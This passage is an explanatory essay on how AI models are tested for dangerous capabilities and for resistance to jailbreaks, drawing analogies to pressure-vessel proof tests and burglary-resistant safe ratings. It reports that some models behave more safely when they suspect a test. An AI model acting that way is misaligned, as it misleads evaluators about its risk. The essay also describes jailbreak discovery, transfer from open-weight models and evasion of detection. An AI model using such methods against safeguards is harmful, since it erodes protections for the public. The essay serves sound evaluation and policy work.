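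Small token budgets were reasonable for older models, which soon lost track of what they were doing and gained little from more tokens. AISI found that this had changed with models released from November 2025. Ordinary users can also afford large budgets. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10, and all cost less than $60.

The gains continued at higher budgets in longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular skill to get this improvement.

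Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens. With 100 million it averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, and its performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

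AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget is a larger overload for short tasks than for long ones. No model finished the 32-step attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens may be a heavy overload for a five-minute task but far too low to test a 20-hour one. At that limit, the best models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours 80 per cent of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours.

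### Plateaus made by the test

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a curve may flatten because of the test itself, and testers may mistake this for the most the model can do. A step limit, a time limit or poor handling of the model's notes can stop progress while the model still has tokens left.

Researchers ran six models on five sets of tasks with unusually large token budgets. They counted a score as still rising if, over the last doubling of the budget, it grew at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

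| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain from the increase | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Some |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some |
| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All |
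| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

On HealthBench, scores plateaued much earlier with one long attempt than with ten shorter ones. When the researchers split the same total budget into ten separate attempts and counted the best, the share of tasks on which the models met a set standard rose from 50 to 78 per cent. But in mathematics, some of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Testers who try only one way of using the budget can therefore mistake that method's limit for the model's.

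On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly added 25 points when the researchers told them whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. Giving such feedback in a test is realistic for someone attacking software, who can see whether an attack has worked, but too generous for someone who would have to run an experiment to learn whether an attempt had succeeded.

The same researchers also found signs of levelling off on the 32-step attack. A later version of Mythos Preview reached a plateau at a high average, though short of all 32 steps, and one of the older models did so at a much lower average. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, however, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

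### A margin measured in tokens

Suppose that testers measure how often a model succeeds at a set of dangerous tasks, and that its developer has put the capability threshold at 60 per cent. The model succeeds 20 per cent of the time with 1 million tokens per task, 30 per cent with 10 million and 40 per cent with 100 million. Each tenfold increase adds 10 points:

success (per cent) = 20 + 10 log₁₀(tokens/1 million)

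If this continues, the model will reach 50 per cent at 1 billion tokens and 60 per cent at 10 billion. The estimated margin beyond the test is therefore a factor of 100 in effort. If the developer expects even its most determined users to spend no more than 10 million tokens per task, the test had a proof ratio of 10.

The testers have demonstrated only the tenfold overload. They extrapolated the further hundredfold from a line through three points, much as engineers extrapolate from a diagnostic test on a bridge to heavier loads. The curve might flatten before 60 per cent, or it might steepen if the model becomes able to complete the longest tasks.

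Small errors also move the crossing point a long way. With 100 tasks, the success rate could easily be wrong by 5 points. If the true figure at 100 million tokens were 45 per cent and the slope stayed the same, the line would cross the threshold at about 3.2 billion tokens, and the margin would be 32-fold. Better agent software that added another 5 points at every budget would then reduce the margin to tenfold.

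A hundredfold margin may also cost little to overcome. Judging by the costs AISI reported, a million tokens costs very roughly 20 cents to $1.20, so an attempt with 10 billion tokens would cost between $2,000 and $12,000. That would deter a casual user, but the adversary OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, with at least a million dollars, could afford more than 80 such attempts.

The margin shrinks as computing gets cheaper, because users can buy more tokens for the same money. A hundredfold margin lasts less than seven years if the price halves every year, and two years if it falls tenfold every year. A passing result also expires because developers can improve a model after release.

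### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may choose another, and the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

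The Code treats the test load and the margin separately. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, using tools and agent software at least equal to those expected in use. This requirement alone amounts to a minimum proof ratio of 1. When developers decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for incomplete elicitation, later gains in capability and people getting around safeguards. The Code requires this margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number.

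The Code is more exact about the resources for testing. Under it, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, and testers must have enough computing power for long runs and repeats. The Code is also more exact about theft of a model's weights. The attackers that developers must protect against include a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. With a similar description of the people who might misuse a model, testers would know what service load to assume.

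Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. Its main text sets neither a numerical margin nor a minimum level of elicitation. It recommends that developers whose models reach a threshold make a "strong argument" that serious harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold.

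Some of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy include the user's effort. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns what a well-resourced team could do, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The threshold for automated research can be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Testers can use these figures to set part of the service load, but not to decide how far to exceed it. Anthropic also promises a new report on its models' risks every three to six months, which limits how long it can rely on an old result.

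OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*. The second version, from 2025, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

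The rewrite followed tests of a new model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the threshold above High. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. A developer that acts when it can't rule out a threshold has a margin, because it starts to prepare before the tests are conclusive. This margin has no number, and its size depends on how readily the staff admit doubt.

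As of 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used an "alert threshold", a test result meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level of capability before the next round of tests. This is closer to an engineer's margin, though its usefulness depends on the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level.

None of these documents sets a proof ratio for elicitation. The ratios for pressure vessels began largely as convention, but they let an owner check whether a maker had applied the required load. A developer could allow a similar check by publishing the effort it expects from users, the effort it used in its tests, and the score that would count as a failure.

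### Whether heavy elicitation overstates the risk

Few users have a million dollars, a team of specialists or the patience for hundreds of attempts. The tests can also be easier than real attacks. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so its results do not show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In biology, most of OpenAI's tests use harmless stand-ins for important steps, and scoring well on them is much easier than making a working weapon. A developer that restricts a useful model because of what it did in an unrealistic test is like an owner who destroys a serviceable vessel by testing it at too high a pressure.

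These objections are fair, but several concern the realism of the task rather than the amount of effort. An undefended network is too easy a target however many tokens the model can use. Testers can correct this by adding defenders, as AISI plans to do. Cutting the number of tokens would leave the network undefended and hide what the model can do with more time.

Skilled attackers are rare, but this is less reassuring when a model's weights are public. One capable person can retrain the model and share the result, and everyone who downloads it benefits from that work. People have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. The service load is therefore the effort of the most capable person willing to share, however rare such people are.

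A test with a large budget may still underestimate what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues used budgets far above the usual ones, but they describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they kept their agent software simple. The network also has no defenders, which can make the danger look greater than it is, and nobody has shown that these two errors cancel out.

For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, a moderate overload may be enough. The developer can limit how many tokens each user spends, watch for misuse and tighten the rules if a later test goes badly. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, so the test has to allow for the strongest adversary and the cheapest computing of later years. By that standard, OpenAI's million-dollar adversary was a sensible minimum for gpt-oss, and a proof ratio of about 1 left little margin for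 a stronger one.

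## Why an attacker's effort does not behave like a physical load

OpenAI tested what gpt-oss could do by removing the model's refusals. Most people use models that run on the developer's computers behind safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate programs that screen what users send and what the model answers. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report tests of both the model's abilities and its safeguards. A model may seem safe only because it can't yet do much harm, and the same safeguards may not be enough for a more capable successor.

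In a safeguard test, people pose as attackers and try to get harmful help from the protected model. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past the safeguards, and it is called universal if it works on a wide range of harmful requests. The test resembles a proof test because experts try harder than most attackers would, and if they fail, the developer infers that weaker attackers will fail too.

For a pressure vessel, that inference relies on facts that normally go unstated. Pressure has a single scale, and a vessel that holds 130 bar also holds 100. Failing to burst a vessel does not make the water any better at bursting it. If one vessel bursts, the others stay intact, and steel behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Each of these facts at least partly fails to hold for AI safeguards.

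### No single scale of effort

An attacker's effort, like the effort in a capability test, has no single unit. Attackers spend expert time, computing and money, and use what others have published.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its model GPT-5.6. Yet AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of pre-launch testing, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent. The comparison isn't exact, because part of OpenAI's search may have come after AISI's tests. Still, nobody could have predicted the testers' results from the GPU-hours alone.

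*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes a common scale for attackers' effort, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform during an attack. Evaluators can then report how much computation attacks need to succeed, say, half the time. The scale is useful for comparing automated attacks, but a person's good idea may need almost no computation.

### Surviving more does not imply surviving less

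An attacker with seven hours can do everything the same attacker could do in ten minutes, so effort is ordered like pressure. But water at 130 bar pushes on every part of the wall at once, whereas testers try only a few of the things that seven hours would allow. A safeguard that has resisted a long and sophisticated attack may therefore still fail against a simple request that the testers never sent.

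AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes some models that answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak but refused others of the same general kind. Safeguards can be even more uneven between subjects. In his 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said his team at AISI needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The developer had put most of its safeguard work into biology. A bridge can likewise be strong in bending and weak in shear, but engineers know to check both, whereas nobody has a complete list of harmful requests.

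### What a clean test shows about rare failures

Suppose that one request in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. Testers send 10,000 requests, chosen at random from the kinds that users send. The chance that none of them gets through is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 = 0.905

The testers therefore find nothing about 90 per cent of the time. If users then send 10 million requests, about 100 will get through.

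A clean result does put a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers can ask how high p could be before a clean result had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean requests, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the 10 million requests that users will send would still produce 3,000 failures. The testers need 300,000 clean requests to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and 30 million, three times as many as users will send, to show that it is below 1 in 10 million.

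Engineers overload an item so that they do not have to wait for a rare failure in ordinary use. A weak vessel that might last thousands of days at ordinary pressure bursts on the first day at 130 bar. Sending a model more ordinary requests does not make each request more likely to cause a failure.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close each request came to succeeding, much as bridge engineers read strain gauges instead of only checking whether the bridge holds. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a request it nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured these chances for requests about dangerous substances. A model calculates a probability for each word it might write next, so the researchers could calculate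 the chance of a specific harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

They found that the most successful request's chance of success rises predictably as the number of requests grows. If Q is the chance of success that only one request in n reaches, the logarithm of Q shrinks in size by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in n. For example, if Q is 10⁻⁶ when n is 100 and 10⁻⁴ when n is 1,000, the exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be 2.7 when n is 10,000, 1.8 when n is 100,000 and 1.2 when n is 1 million.

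| Number of requests | Chance that the most successful one gets a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The actual method fits a line to the ten highest chances in the sample. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good for such a long extrapolation, but still coarse. With an error of up to a factor of ten, the table's forecast of 1 in 60 could mean anything from 1 in 6 to 1 in 600. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

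The measured chance also covers only one exact wording of an answer, and a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most successful request would get an answer with the keyword more than half the time.

Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70 per cent. The forecasts were reliable, but they covered only slightly more than twice as many requests as they were based on. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from its coding tool, Codex.

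Jones and colleagues assumed that requests in service would come from the same mix as those in the test, and that attackers would not adapt to the model. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

### Attackers who learn

The 3/n rule applies only to independent trials with a fixed failure rate. An adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes approach in response, violates both conditions. Each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, and the chance of success rises as the attacker learns.

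Suppose there is a single weakness among 100,000 possibilities. An attacker who guesses at random will need about 50,000 attempts on average. If each reply let the attacker rule out half of the remaining possibilities, 17 attempts would be enough, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Attackers learn far less than that from real replies, but even a little information from each one makes a large difference over many attempts. Once attackers find a request that works, they can send it again, and it will almost always succeed.

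Skill changes the rate even without this kind of feedback. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. They made 1,000 attacks by combining publicly known techniques at random, and experts guided the choice of another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks.

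| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3 per cent) | 385 (77 per cent) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8 per cent) | 231 (46 per cent) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Experts succeeded against Gemini about 26 times as often as the random attacks did. The random attacks still helped find weak areas, because they succeeded most in largely the same fields as the experts. No random attack succeeded against Claude or GPT-5.6, which by the 3/n rule implies that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such attacks would work. This bound does not cover adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues deliberately left for a later edition.

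Researchers have adapted their attacks to particular defences and broken several that had passed fixed tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore treats a model's response to plainly harmful requests and its resistance to deliberate attack as separate properties. Two models with similar scores on the first can differ greatly on the second.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests for misuse work only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state's specialists. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they often lack time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers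 now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model stays in service. Five testers working one 40-hour week put in 200 hours. A thousand hobbyists each spending an hour a week put in 26,000 hours in six months. The testers may be much more skilled, but measured in hours, their test has a proof ratio of less than 0.01.

### One break reaches every copy

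A bad weld weakens one vessel, and even when a whole batch shares a design fault, each vessel fails only under its own load. But all users of an AI model use copies of the same weights, usually behind the same safeguards, so a universal jailbreak that works for one person will probably work for anyone who learns of it.

Failures can also carry over from one model to another. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that worked directly on leading ones. Attackers can therefore practise where no developer is watching.

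Identical copies also have advantages. A developer doesn't need to check each copy for manufacturing faults, the way satellite makers test each flight unit, and can deliver a fix to every user at once. But if the weights have been published, the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

### Whether the model behaves the same in service

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and some behave more safely when they do. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent when it did not. If suspicion caused the difference, the test result would understate the risk in service. But the tasks that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious dangers.

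The evidence from other experiments is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments that changed how strongly a model registered that it was in a test. The model's behaviour changed too, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might also behave worse in a test because its simulated actions have no real consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that once researchers have documented a difference between behaviour in tests and in use, developers should narrow their safety claims to match, whatever the cause.

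A more ordinary mismatch between the tested system and the released one arises when the developer changes the safeguards after the test. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyber attacks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version, which users received, held up.

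### Patching a weakness and repeating the test

OpenAI says it will "reproduce, mitigate and retest" reported jailbreaks. This is sensible maintenance, because it stops other people from using the same jailbreak. But if the retest uses only the attack that led to the patch, a pass shows little more than that the patch works.

A pipeline operator who replaces a burst pipe and raises the pressure again learns much more than someone who fixes a flaw and repeats the known attack. The second pressure test loads the new pipe and every other weld in the section, including any that were about to fail. Repeating the attack does not test weaknesses that nobody has found.

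Those weaknesses seem to be common. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported on GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones, according to Penligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers consistently find new ones. A fix can also be narrow. In the FAR.AI tests, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as easy to break in the other four fields, or easier.

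A better retest brings in new attackers who don't know what the previous ones found. The overlap between the two sets of findings also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain. Suppose two teams work separately and each finds 20. If 16 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20/16, or 25, and together the teams have found 24 of them. If only two are the same, the estimate is 20 × 20/2, or 200, and fixing all 38 known weaknesses would leave about 162. This method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, but teams with similar training tend to find the same ones, so the true total is probably higher.

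### How safes earn a rating in minutes

Security engineers have long worked with defences that a determined attacker can eventually defeat, so they ask how much effort that would take. Testers rate burglary-resistant safes, for example, by trying to break into them.

The American standard from the product-testing organisation UL (2009) has classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. According to *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, by the manufacturer American Security Safes, a TL-15 safe must resist two skilled attackers for 15 minutes. The attackers have the maker's drawings, and only the time they spend using tools on the safe counts. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least 6 square inches (39 square centimetres). TL-15 covers attacks on the door and front face only, so a buyer whose safe is exposed on all sides needs TL-15X6 instead.

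The European method also takes account of tools. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reproduces the European standard, gives the formula

resistance value = (minutes of tool use × tool coefficient) + basic values of the tools

Each tool has a coefficient, which is higher if its noise, smoke or fumes make discovery more likely, and a basic value, which reflects how hard it is to obtain, transport and use. If a team makes a hole in six minutes with a tool whose coefficient is 10 and basic value is 25, the safe scores 6 × 10 + 25 = 85 resistance units. Grade III requires at least 80 units for a hole about 12.5 centimetres across and 120 for an opening large enough to count as complete access. Grade X requires 900 and 1,350 units for the same two openings.

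The test team studies the drawings, may try out attacks beforehand, and then chooses the attacks most likely to give the lowest score. According to the standard, a real burglary is likely to take considerably longer than the test, and the test results depend on the testers' skill.

This approach accounts for several ways attackers differ from physical loads. It puts different tools on a common scale, and it uses attackers who think and who know more than most burglars. The rating is also useful to an owner who can get help in time. If guards reach the building ten minutes after an alarm, a safe that resists attack for 15 minutes is probably enough.

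### Hours and dollars to defeat an AI model

Evaluators now rate AI safeguards in a similar way. AISI tested two models released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Jailbreaking the first took an expert ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak using its toolkit of random attacks.

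| Model and type of harm | Evaluator | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, biology | AISI | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later, biology | AISI | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyber attacks | AISI | 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5, any of five fields | FAR.AI | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, any of five fields | FAR.AI | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, any of five fields | FAR.AI | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

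These ratings are better evidence than a pass alone because they record how hard the testers tried. They can be used to compare models that the same team has attacked with the same methods. They also show where a developer's work has made models more resistant to attack. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the improvement mainly to investment in safeguards.

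But the AI ratings are cruder than those for safes. Davies calls hours of attack "a pretty rough metric". AISI's ten minutes exclude the work of discovering the public weakness, so the figures for its first two models measure partly different things. The safe standard would at least have given the tools a basic value. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that its result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety".

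Time also protects a safe better than it protects a model, because a burglar has to repeat the work and risk discovery at every safe, while an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If seven hours of expert work costs $1,400 and the jailbreak then works for 1,000 requests, the cost is $1.40 per request, and it keeps falling as more people use the jailbreak. A rating in hours can work as it does for a safe only if the developer detects the attack while it is under way and shuts the attacker out. An attacker may avoid this by practising on an open-weight model or by repeatedly opening new accounts.

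A high rating can still deter people with little skill or money, and it gives others time to prepare before dangerous help becomes widely available. But how much the rating protects the public depends on the alternatives. If two models are equally capable and one costs $14,000 to break and the other $58, a sensible attacker will choose the cheaper one.

### How a rating expires

A safe's rating can become outdated even if the safe stays in perfect condition. The 2012 revision of the European standard added an optional test of how well the safes in cash machines resist gas explosions. A certificate issued under the earlier version does not cover that attack.

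Ratings for AI safeguards can expire much faster. If someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the next attacker may need only minutes to use it. A patch can restore some of the lost resistance, but after a patch or a new model version, the old figure applies to a system no longer in use. Davies reports that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time developers improved their defences, and he expects outside attackers to do the same.

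Attackers' tools are also improving. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, broke through in all 12 attempts.

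That attack targeted a network, not another model's safeguards, so it doesn't show how quickly GPT-6.2 Astra could find a jailbreak. But developers already automate part of that search, and attackers can do the same with any capable model they can access. An expert who needed seven hours in 2025 might need much less time with such help. The European safe standard requires testers to record the date, every tool they used and how long they used it. Evaluators who rate a model in expert hours could record the same details about the AI tools those experts had.
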